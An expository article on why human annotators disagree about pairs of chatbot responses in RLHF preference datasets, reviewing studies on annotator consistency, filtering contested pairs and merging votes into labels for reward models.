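| Errors | False or broken output | Whether a response is wrong and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

People can split over a pair when the request is underspecified. In one HelpSteer2 prompt, the user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displays a command prompt and waits for input, and both are reasonable readings of "pretend".

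The columns add up to 161% and 162% because a disagreement can have several causes. Refusals were a much more common cause in MultiPref, which includes prompts from a dataset designed to provoke harmful answers.

The three authors often disagreed about the causes. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. With partial credit for overlapping sets, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 and 0.62, so only the MultiPref figure reaches Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. The percentages also come from at most 150 pairs per dataset, so small differences between causes mean little.

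### Is most disagreement taste rather than error?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections rather than annotator errors". They say that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of these disagreements. Taste is a plausible explanation for many of them, but the study can't show how many it actually explains.

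Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses rather than asking annotators why they voted as they did. When one response is much longer than the other, a reader can always suggest verbosity as the cause. To test this, researchers could check whether pairs on which annotators agreed differ in length just as often. If they do, a difference in length does little to explain why people disagree. Zhang and colleagues don't report this comparison.

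The "errors" row covers mistakes in the responses, which one annotator may notice and another miss. It doesn't cover annotators guessing, misreading a response or clicking the wrong button, because these leave no trace in the text. The 14% and 24% therefore aren't estimates of annotator error. The study also left out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, which are probably the ones where guessing matters most.

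Other research suggests that apparent differences of opinion can be errors, as when Chatbot Arena users overlooked factual mistakes. *VariErr NLI* (2024) tested a different task, in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators explained their labels. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after they reviewed their own labels, and to 0.69 after they reviewed one another's.

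Dropping labels that reviewers reject tends to raise agreement even if the reviewers are wrong, so there may have been less error than the 0.69 suggests. The rise to 0.50 is stronger evidence of error because people were rejecting their own labels. But questions about what follows from a sentence have right answers more often than questions about which chatbot response is better.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that the meaning of disagreement depends on how subjective the task is. If two people count how often a name appears in a document and get different totals, at least one is wrong. If they disagree about whether a remark is sexist, they may be drawing on different experiences and beliefs. A vote on two chatbot responses can involve checking facts, guessing what the user meant and applying personal taste, so one dataset can contain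 both kinds of disagreement.

More detailed instructions can raise agreement without making the labels more useful. Kraus and Kroll recount how UCLA researchers classifying violence in television programmes concentrated on getting their annotators to agree, and ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Telling annotators to always prefer the shorter response would similarly remove many disagreements about verbosity, but the labels would then reflect the rule instead of what users want.

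The best evidence for taste would be the same people disagreeing in the same way across many pairs. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a statistical model that can be used to detect this pattern. It divides the variation in labels among item difficulty, each annotator's stable tendencies, and particular pairs of annotators who regularly agree or clash. In the paper's case study, stable differences between people were a major source of disagreement, and ambiguous items alone couldn't explain it. The model could be applied to MultiPref, whose 189 annotators judged about 225 pairs each. That should be enough to check whether the people who preferred the short necklace answer usually prefer short answers.

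### How often do people repeat their own choices?

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons and favoured the same response both times in 68% of them. They were more consistent about strong preferences (34 of 46) than slight ones (17 of 29), as expected, but with so few comparisons the gap could be due to chance.

These people should have had clearer preferences than most annotators, because the prompts were their own questions to ChatGPT and a language model had selected pairs with substantial differences. But some of the 24 changes may have been small. The scale included "about the same", so moving from "slightly better" to a tie counted as inconsistent, as did reversing a choice.

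Ignoring ties, a rate of 68% has two very different explanations:

- Everyone has an 80% chance of choosing their favourite each time, so they make the same choice twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.
- About 36% of people have firm preferences and the other 64% toss a coin, which gives 0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68.

Repeating the question once wouldn't distinguish the two cases. If each person answered it ten times independently, 11% would choose the same response every time in the first case, compared with 36% in the second. In practice, people would remember their earlier answers, so their answers wouldn't be independent.

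Annotators with identical tastes can still disagree, because people don't always make the same choice when they see a pair again. If every annotator had an 80% chance of choosing response A over response B, two annotators would agree 68% of the time. Differences in taste would make people agree with one another less often than with themselves. Measuring that gap requires knowing how often annotators agree with themselves and with one another on the same pairs. The two-person agreement rates of 60–80% in most studies come from other datasets, so they can't be compared directly with the 68%.

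Some studies find much more stable choices. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual chatbot responses, repeated 10% of comparisons with the responses in the opposite order. On average, people gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time, so few of them can have been choosing by position. The differences in quality may have been more obvious than in the memory study, or people may have remembered their answers.

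The order of the responses may have had a small effect on votes in HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues found that the second response won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Most of this gap came from "slightly better" votes, where a habit of favoring one position would have the most influence. But stronger models may have written the second response more often. Showing annotators some pairs in both orders would have distinguished between the two explanations.

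Annotators can also be careful and consistent and still disagree. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, not which one they preferred. When the two responses were identical, as a check on attention, 46 of 48 judgements gave the top score. Annotators were also highly consistent when they saw the same pairs again much later in reverse order. Yet the correlation between different annotators was only 0.445 for similarity of meaning, compared with 0.688 for similarity of form.

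### When people defend a choice they didn't make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how well annotators keep track of their own votes. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot responses and then explained each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly presented the response they had rejected as their choice. The participants failed to detect 91% of the 200 swaps.

One participant preferred an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The explanation page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised this other answer as "specific and accurate".

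The experiment shows that a written justification is poor evidence of a firm preference. It doesn't show that the original votes were arbitrary, because nobody had to make the same choice again. The page showed only one response, so people had to notice the swap from memory, and a person can have a real preference between two unfamiliar texts but soon forget which one they chose. Some participants didn't report a swap but wrote explanations that fitted their original choice, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swap.

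### Do some votes express no preference at all?

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should check whether votes express preferences before deciding how to combine them. The idea comes from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost random answers. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway.

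Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response and illustrate them with PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses out of 100. The table shows scores that one person gave to the same response at different times.

| Type | Meaning | Example | Scores | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but answers anyway | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or reduce its weight |
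| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 | Ask a better question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The person is confused or inattentive | A response that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, though it may not be settled | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection | 63, 85 | Use it for training |

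They propose four diagnostics:

1. Repeat the same item later.
2. Reword it without changing its meaning.
3. Change the order of the responses.
4. Compare a person's answers to several items about the same value.

The cheapest way to measure an annotator's consistency is to repeat 5–8% of their items, with at least twenty other items before each repeat. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15–20 repeats per person. That is enough to spot someone who answers almost at random but not to rank annotators precisely. With twenty repeats, a person whose true consistency is 70% could easily score from 50% to 90%.

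None of these checks would detect annotators who each interpret the question consistently but differently from one another. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can give exactly the same answers when asked again. Finding such differences takes interviews or statistical comparisons between groups.

#### How common are votes without a preference?

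The evidence from PRISM is thin. Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 cases where one person had scored nearly identical material at least 15 points apart. Only 65 of these involved an identical prompt and response, and 44 of those also came from the same model. They classified 25 of the 44 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine preference. They looked only at inconsistent scores, so the 57% doesn't show how common non-attitudes are across all PRISM ratings.

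The classification also depended on what the researchers thought people could reasonably have a preference about. They classified all 18 inconsistencies about generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes because they could think of no sensible reason for the scores to differ. But the filter allowed the earlier conversations to differ. One person gave scores of 100 and 50 to the same reply to a message of thanks for helpful advice, and may have been scoring the advice itself.

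PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, provides evidence on whether wording affects ratings. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently. However, the average rating also fell from 79.6 to 64.7 between those two prompts, so many people may have seen a real difference between rapidly increasing reactivity while "ignoring alarms" and maximising power output.

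#### The filtering test

To see whether inconsistent annotators affect the labels, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as in a random set.

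People with below-median ratios rated harm 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers simulated majority votes by drawing five annotators per prompt, with 50 as the threshold for harm. They report that filtering out the less consistent annotators flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts.

That figure may be too high. According to an appendix, 17 labels changed when only the more consistent annotators were kept, and 11 changed when only the less consistent ones were kept. Together these make 28 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, or 18.7%, so the headline figure appears to combine the two tests. If so, filtering out the less consistent annotators changed about 11% of the labels.

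More basically, the ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers. A theme can include both mild and severe prompts, and someone who distinguishes between them will have a wider spread than someone who gives them all 90. People who rate everything in a theme near 100 also have little room to vary, which may partly explain why the "consistent" annotators gave higher ratings. The test shows that the choice of annotators affects the labels, but not that the filtered labels are closer to people's real views. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

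#### Can an unstable choice still be a preference?

A preference arguably doesn't need to be stable to be useful. If a person chooses A over B 75% of the time, they will make the same choice twice only 62.5% of the time, but they still have a weak preference that can be measured, equivalent to a reward difference of 1.10.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. They object when there is no preference to measure, or when the choice depends on something irrelevant, such as the wording or the order of the responses.

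Random guesses weaken the result of a vote, while a shared habit can reverse it. Suppose 30 of 50 annotators each have an 80% chance of choosing A, and the other 20 have no preference. If those 20 guess, A gets about 34 votes. A still wins, but the implied reward difference falls from 1.39 to 0.75. If all 20 instead choose the longer response, and B is longer, B wins by about 26 to 24. Collecting more votes from the same kinds of people won't correct this reversal.

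### When people accept more than one response

A forced choice can also make people look more divided than they are. The date of Malaysia's independence, for example, could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. An annotator might accept either date but still have to choose one.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how often people find more than one response acceptable. Twenty Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work, and could accept as many as they liked. Each prompt had three responses and three raters, so a response needed two acceptances for a majority. On 85 prompts (79%), more than one response reached a majority, so choosing a single winner would discard others that most raters had accepted.

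With only three raters, however, majorities are easy to reach. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If every judgement were an independent random draw with that probability:

1. A response would win a majority 72% of the time.
2. At least two of the three responses would do so on 80% of prompts.

The observed 79% is almost exactly what chance would produce, so it isn't evidence that raters agreed about which responses were acceptable. A stricter test gives a similar result, with all three raters accepting more than one response on 23 prompts (21%), compared with about 18% expected by chance.

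The individual answers are better evidence that people often find several responses acceptable. In 225 of 321 cases (70%), a participant accepted at least two of the three responses to a prompt. The instructions may have encouraged this by saying that there was no single correct answer and that participants could accept any number.

Chua and colleagues also argue that picking one winner per prompt distorts which responses seem most popular. Responses in position A won on 57 prompts and those in position B on 36, although B had slightly more acceptances overall (220 against 212). But 44 prompts had no unique winner, and an arbitrary rule broke the ties. If that rule favoured A, it would explain much of A's lead, and the distortion would come from the tie-breaking and the small number of raters as well as from choosing one winner.

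A person may find two responses good enough and still strongly prefer one, but participants in this study were never asked to choose. If the same people marked every response they accepted and then picked a favourite, researchers could see how many split votes come from annotators who accepted both responses.

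## Does it help to train only on pairs that people agree about?

Researchers who collect several votes per pair often delete the pairs that people split over. Wang and colleagues did this for HelpSteer2-Preference. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of the samples from its benchmark because annotators couldn't reach a consensus. Other researchers select pairs by how strongly one person preferred a response. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on pairs where someone had called one response "much better", because people had often changed their minds when they had called it "slightly better".

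The argument for deleting contested pairs is that their labels are unreliable. If 26 of 50 people prefer response A, a slightly different group might have preferred B, whereas if 49 of them prefer A, almost any other group would too.

The argument for keeping pairs that people disagree about is that people agree most readily about obvious differences, so a reward model trained only on agreed pairs may never learn to judge close ones. A partly trained policy rarely makes obvious mistakes, so its reward model mostly has to rank answers that are all fairly good. Bakshi and Bose's drawer-opening robot failed for a similar reason.

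### How much does one vote teach?

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare a lopsided pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is. They make this precise with Fisher information, a measure of how tightly data pin down an unknown quantity. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one vote carries this much information about the reward difference:

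information = p(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that an annotator prefers response A. The table compares this with the reliability of a majority label from three votes.

| Underlying split | Information from one vote | Votes needed to equal one vote on an even split | Chance that a majority of three picks the more popular response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 0.25 | 1.0 | No favourite |
| 60 to 40 | 0.24 | 1.0 | 65% |
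| 70 to 30 | 0.21 | 1.2 | 78% |
| 80 to 20 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 90% |
| 90 to 10 | 0.09 | 2.8 | 97% |
| 98 to 2 | 0.02 | 12.8 | 99.9% |

A vote on an evenly split pair gives nearly three times as much information as a vote on a pair split 90 to 10. But as agreement rises from an even split, the information per vote falls slowly at first, while the labels quickly become more reliable. At 70 to 30, a vote still gives 84% of the maximum information.

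Training on majority labels loses the advantage of a contested pair, because it treats a 26 to 24 vote like a unanimous one and pushes the scores apart in a nearly random direction. The information argument therefore favours contested pairs only if training uses the votes themselves.

Even then, an even split can be uninformative. The full formula that Shen, Sun and Ton use also depends on how much the two responses differ:

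information about the weights = Σ (x_A − x_B)(x_A − x_B)ᵀ p(1 − p)

The lists x_A and x_B hold the features the network extracts from each response, and the weights turn those features into a score. The sum runs over all votes. Two nearly identical responses will split the votes evenly, and those votes will barely change the weights because x_A − x_B is close to zero.

When two responses differ in only one feature, a vote split of about 92 to 8 gives the most information about that feature's weight. A bigger difference in the feature makes its weight easier to estimate, until the votes become almost unanimous. Contested pairs are most useful when the responses differ greatly in ways that cancel out, as when one is more thorough and the other is clearer.

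An even split can also hide a large difference in quality. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes pairs that are hard because the responses are close in value from pairs that are hard because the difference is easy to miss. If one response contains a serious but subtle error and few annotators check for it, the votes may split about evenly. Xing models the log-odds of a vote as

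log-odds = η + βΔ

where Δ is the difference in value that a careful judge would see, β is the attention annotators pay to it, and η covers habits such as favouring a familiar format. The number of votes needed to find out which response is better grows in proportion to 1/(β²Δ²), so halving the attention quadruples the number. Deleting such a pair loses an important example, but keeping it with a majority label adds a nearly random one. It would be better to give annotators more time or better tools.

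Pairs with high agreement can also cause a reward model to rank responses incorrectly. In one of Xing's examples, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, because annotators pay most attention to the difference between B and C. A is the best response and wins both its comparisons, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all three pairs ranks B first. Keeping only the pair with 88% agreement wouldn't help, because it contains no information about A.

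### Four sets of summaries

In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) used OpenAI's Reddit summaries to test the effect of agreement. They included only comparisons with more than one annotator. In one example, all 22 annotators preferred the same summary of a post about dating a married man. In another, two summaries of a question about a road trip received 11 votes each.

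The researchers built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons:

- Comparisons with the highest agreement, favouring those with many votes.
- Comparisons with the lowest agreement, also favouring those with many votes.
- A spread of agreement levels that matched the original data.
- A random selection.

They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other randomly chosen comparisons. The model trained on the spread improved fastest and reached the highest accuracy. The model trained on the lowest-agreement set learned more slowly and did clearly worse than the other three.

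Gooding and Mansoor then compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives Kendall rank correlations, which are 1 if the model and the experts rank the summaries in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. "Consistency" means the summary matches the facts in the article.

| Training set | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
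| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The model trained on the spread of agreement levels did best on coherence and relevance, which automatic measures usually capture poorly. Gooding and Mansoor conclude that models learn different aspects of quality from pairs with different levels of agreement. The random set makes this doubtful because, as they acknowledge, its mix of agreement levels was close to that of the spread, yet the two models' correlations with consistency were 0.69 and 0.35. Since two such similar sets can produce a difference of 0.34, agreement may not explain the smaller differences between the highest-agreement set and the random one. Only the lowest-agreement set stands out on all four qualities.

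In the last test, Gooding and Mansoor used each reward model to train a small language model to summarise Reddit posts. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference text. The spread again gave the highest scores before overfitting began, and the lowest-agreement set gave the worst. With the highest-agreement set, two of the three ROUGE scores didn't improve. This suggests that a reward model can do well on held-out comparisons and still work poorly for training. But ROUGE is a weak measure of quality. One version, ROUGE-L, had correlations of only 0.07 to 0.29 with the experts' ratings.

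The test covers only one task, and the four sets may overlap considerably. Halpern and colleagues found 3,217 pairs with at least two votes in this dataset. If Gooding and Mansoor started from a similar number, setting aside 1,267 for testing would have left fewer than 2,000, too few for even one full training set. They may have counted repeated votes on one pair as separate comparisons, in which case each set contains fewer than 2,000 distinct pairs. The test comparisons also had roughly the same mix of agreement levels as the spread and random sets, which may have favoured the models trained on those sets.

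### Score gaps as a substitute for votes

A paper from the AAAI conference in 2025 appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, recommend training on pairs with a large and consistent difference between the responses. They considered collecting more votes but calculated that estimating a vote share to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 97 votes if the pair is evenly split and 35 if the split is 90 to 10. They used a reward model's scores instead:

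preference difference = |r(A) − r(B)|

They applied this metric to HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of conversations with one human label per pair:

1. Train a reward model on all the pairs set aside for reward modelling.
2. Calculate the preference difference for each pair.
3. Keep the pairs with the largest differences, from 40% to 90% of the data.
4. Train a new reward model on those pairs and use it to train a policy.
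5. Ask GPT-4 whether the policy's response is better than the one that the human annotator preferred.

The table gives the policies' win rates. The last row is for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model.

| Model | Before preference training | All pairs | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset | Share of pairs in the large-gap subset |
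|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 44.1% | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.1% | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.1% | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B with DPO | 53.1% | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

Lin and colleagues report the best result from several subset sizes, which makes the large-gap subsets' advantage over the full dataset look somewhat larger than it is. They report the random subsets the same way, though, and the large-gap subsets still beat those by 6 to 11 points. Filtering more heavily than the best setting generally lowered win rates. The researchers suggest that the remaining pairs taught too simple a preference, which is the usual argument against keeping only the clearest pairs.

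The metric predicts how consistently one language model answers, but it doesn't measure human agreement, because a model can give consistent answers on a pair that people disagree about. To check the metric, Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge 512 pairs twelve times each. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on more than half, and its judgements matched the human label 83% of the time. Among the fifth with the smallest gaps, it gave the same answer every time on fewer than 40%, and its judgements matched the label less than half the time.

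When Lin and colleagues trained reward models on the smallest-gap pairs first, the models were less than 50% accurate. Purely random labels should give about 50%, so these pairs may not be just close calls. Many of their labels may contradict patterns in the rest of the data, which would lead the first reward model to score the two responses about equally.

The paper's theoretical argument for using pairs with large score gaps is weaker than its experiments. For one pair, the loss from a single label differs from the loss from the full vote share by (1 − p) times the gap between the scores, where p is the predicted probability of the labelled winner. This difference is zero when the scores are equal and largest when p is about 0.78, so it doesn't show that the closest pairs are the worst. Lin and colleagues reach that conclusion by averaging (1 − p) and the gap separately, although p depends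 on the gap. The gradients support their view better. On an evenly split pair, a single label gives a gradient of 0.5 that pushes the scores apart, while the vote share gives a gradient of zero.

After filtering, the reward models gave the human-preferred response a higher probability on average, but they were not noticeably more accurate. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, did the opposite and added noise, by swapping the winner and loser on random pairs in four public datasets. With 30% of labels swapped, reward models still kept 79–95% of their best accuracy, but their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5.

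Shen, Sharma and Qin call the datasets extremely resistant to noise, but reporting accuracy as a share of its original level makes the loss look small. A model that falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing, which is right half the time. Random label swaps also differ from contested pairs, because the swaps affect clear and close comparisons equally.

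The same researchers tested whether training works better on pairs of responses whose text differs greatly. Such pairs often helped the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, but made little difference to models with a billion or more. Obvious contrasts may therefore be most useful for training models that start with little knowledge.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, also take the language model's existing preferences into account. They prioritise pairs whose responses get very different scores from a reward model but where the language model doesn't yet favour either response. From about 60,000 pairs, they kept the best 40% by this measure. The two language models they trained on these pairs won 4.7 and 7.1 percentage points more often on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, than models trained on a random 40%.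 The combined measure also worked better than selecting by the reward model's score gap alone. A reward model supplied these labels too, so the result is only weak evidence about human agreement, but it suggests that clear pairs are most useful when the language model hasn't yet learned to favour the better response.

### A direct test with three votes per pair

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test with human votes. Meta was training chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and three annotators judged which response in each pair was more engaging. The researchers then trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the unanimous pairs, every vote on every pair, and one randomly chosen vote per pair.

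The table gives the accuracy of two model designs. A pointwise model scores each response separately, while a pairwise model reads both and picks one. The baseline was not trained on these votes.

| Training data | Pointwise, tested on single votes | Pointwise, tested on unanimous pairs | Pairwise, tested on single votes | Pairwise, tested on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
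| Unanimous pairs | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| Every vote | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random vote | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

Filtering for agreement made almost no difference. For each design, the three versions scored within 0.8 points of one another on unanimous test pairs. The unanimous set must have been smaller, so its pairs may have been more useful on average, but each required three votes, and the researchers discarded the pairs on which people disagreed.

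Agreement mattered more in the test data than in the training data. Training raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points on unanimous test pairs but by no more than 2.4 points on test pairs labeled by a single vote. Nie and colleagues conclude that single votes are too noisy to measure progress but adequate for training. However, a unanimous test set can't show whether a reward model handles close comparisons well.

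They warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement than judgements of engagement. Meta did filter its data about when a chatbot should generate an image without being asked, keeping only examples where reviewers agreed on both the timing and the image prompt.

### Correct labels and agreed labels

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report much larger gains from selecting data. Their company, Skywork AI, collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. Annotators fully checked fewer than 500,000, and software filtered the rest by comparing each pair's label with the judgements of language models and reward models.

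In tests on an early version of the data, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs produced almost no improvement. The following scores are averages over reward model benchmarks after eight rounds of selection:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 83.0 |

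The last row suggests that many of the rejected labels were wrong, because reversing them made them useful for training. Reversing the label on an evenly split pair would only replace one arbitrary winner with another. In a separate check, people agreed with 92% of the reversals.

Better checking also helped more than adding people. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average score from 71.0 to 71.4. When annotators also had guidelines for each pair, and search engines and language models to help check facts and code, they raised it to 74.2. We would expect this from Xing's argument if many differences were real but hard to see.

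Liu and colleagues prioritized objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded pairs that an annotator couldn't decide. But they also searched for pairs similar to those that the reward model ranked incorrectly or with low confidence, so they weren't collecting only easy examples. They had no vote shares, and their results can't separate the effect of dropping disputed pairs from the effect of correcting labels.

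Liu and colleagues also noticed in early experiments that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as formatting, though they say they didn't study this enough to draw firm conclusions. The usual worry is the reverse, that pairs people agree about teach superficial features.

### Why do the results differ?

The experiments selected different things and measured success differently. The table includes the walker experiment for comparison.

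| Experiment | What counted as agreement | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gooding and Mansoor | Two or more human votes | Test accuracy, expert ratings and ROUGE | Lowest agreement was worst, and a spread was best on accuracy |
| Metcalf and colleagues | Fifty human votes | The simulator's reward | Lowest agreement was worst, and random pairs usually beat the highest |
| Lin and colleagues | A reward model's score gap | GPT-4's judgement of the policy | Large gaps were best |
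| Nie and colleagues | Three matching human votes | Accuracy on human votes | Little difference |
| Liu and colleagues | A match with checked labels and other models | Reward model benchmarks | Filtered data were much better |

Training only on the pairs with the least agreement, or the smallest score gaps, worked badly whenever researchers tried it. Removing those pairs from a mixed dataset helped in some studies but not in others, and whether it helps probably depends on how many bad labels the dataset contains.

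Lin and colleagues started from HH-RLHF, which seems very noisy. When Shen, Sharma and Qin added random errors to four datasets, predictions from HH-RLHF were among the quickest to move towards 0.5, which they take as a sign that its labels were already noisy. Filtering such a dataset can remove many mistakes as well as close calls. The walker pairs had fifty votes each, so the majority label was usually a reliable record of what the crowd preferred, and filtering had fewer mistakes to remove.

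The number of votes also determines which pairs a filter removes. With three votes per pair, the vote will be unanimous by chance on 25% of pairs that divide people evenly, and it won't be unanimous on 48% of pairs that divide them 80 to 20. Meta's filter must therefore have kept some pairs that would divide a larger crowd and discarded many with a clear favourite, which could explain why it had so little effect. A filter based on fifty votes would separate clear pairs from contested ones much better.

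Filtering by votes also removes split pairs regardless of what caused the split. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues propose removing pairs on which most annotators contradict themselves when asked again, while treating consistent disagreement between people as genuine.

Finally, whether filtering appears to help depends on the benchmark. Liu and colleagues trained separate reward models on about 40 public datasets. One of these contains 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena users, with no filtering for agreement. The model trained on it averaged 61.7 across seven benchmarks, compared with 68.2 for the model trained on HelpSteer3, where annotators' votes had been filtered for agreement. But on the benchmark of real human preferences, the Arena model scored 69.4 and the HelpSteer3 model scored 65.5. That benchmark also uses Arena votes, which gives the Arena model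 an advantage, and the datasets differ in many other ways. Still, Liu and colleagues suspect that clean training data help partly because most benchmark pairs have a clear winner. If so, filtering will tend to raise benchmark scores even when it doesn't make a reward model better at the close comparisons that a well-trained policy produces.

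## Should the votes be merged into one label, and how many does a pair need?

A company that can afford 30,000 votes could collect one vote on each of 30,000 pairs or three on each of 10,000. If it collects three, it can train on every vote or merge each pair's votes into a majority label. Merging discards part of the information in the extra votes, so the number worth collecting depends partly on whether they will be merged.

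### What merging does to the training target

If every pair has the same number of votes, training on each vote separately is the same as training on soft labels, because the cross-entropy loss is linear in the label. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, prove more generally that any labels that average to the population's vote share produce the same expected loss, whether they are single votes, three-way answers with a tie or exact vote shares.

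Halpern and colleagues use squared error instead of cross-entropy, and the equivalence still holds. The average of (vote − P)² over a pair's votes is (q − P)² + q(1 − q), and the second term doesn't depend on the prediction P. Squared error never exceeds 1, while cross-entropy grows without limit as a wrong prediction becomes more confident.

Majority labels favor the more popular response more often than individual votes do. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A. A majority of three picks A if all three annotators do (0.7³ = 0.343) or if exactly two do (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), for a total of 78%. A majority of eleven picks A 92% of the time. A reward model trained on many similar pairs will learn these higher rates, and the best-fitting reward difference grows from 0.85 with individual votes to 1.29 with majorities of three and 2.47 with majorities of eleven.

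| Votes behind each label | True split 60 to 40 | True split 70 to 30 | True split 90 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 1.29 | 3.55 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 1.64 | 4.75 |
| 11 | 1.12 | 2.47 | 8.13 |

Taking the majority of three votes multiplies all of these differences by 1.5 to 1.6. For close pairs, the factor grows roughly as 0.8√m, where m is the number of votes.

The stretching is harmless if the reward model only has to pick the best of several responses. Sun and colleagues point out that any change to the scores that preserves their order leads to the same choice. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the differences. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to

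π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability for response y and β is the strength of the penalty. Tripling all the rewards has the same effect as cutting β to a third. A team that tunes β by trial and error will correct for most of this without noticing, but a team that keeps the same β after switching from single votes to majorities of eleven will get a policy that drifts much further.

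### How much do exact vote shares help?

Liu, Pan and colleagues used a simulation to test the value of more detailed labels. They treated a large reward model's scores as a population's true preferences and used them to label a public dataset. They then trained two small reward models on the exact vote shares, on one simulated vote per pair, and on labels rounded at random to three or five levels while preserving the average.

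| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per pair | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact vote share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

These accuracies are on RewardBench, whose pairs differ from the training data. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, exact shares raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. Three levels, which correspond to adding a tie option, gave about two-thirds to three-quarters of the gain on RewardBench.

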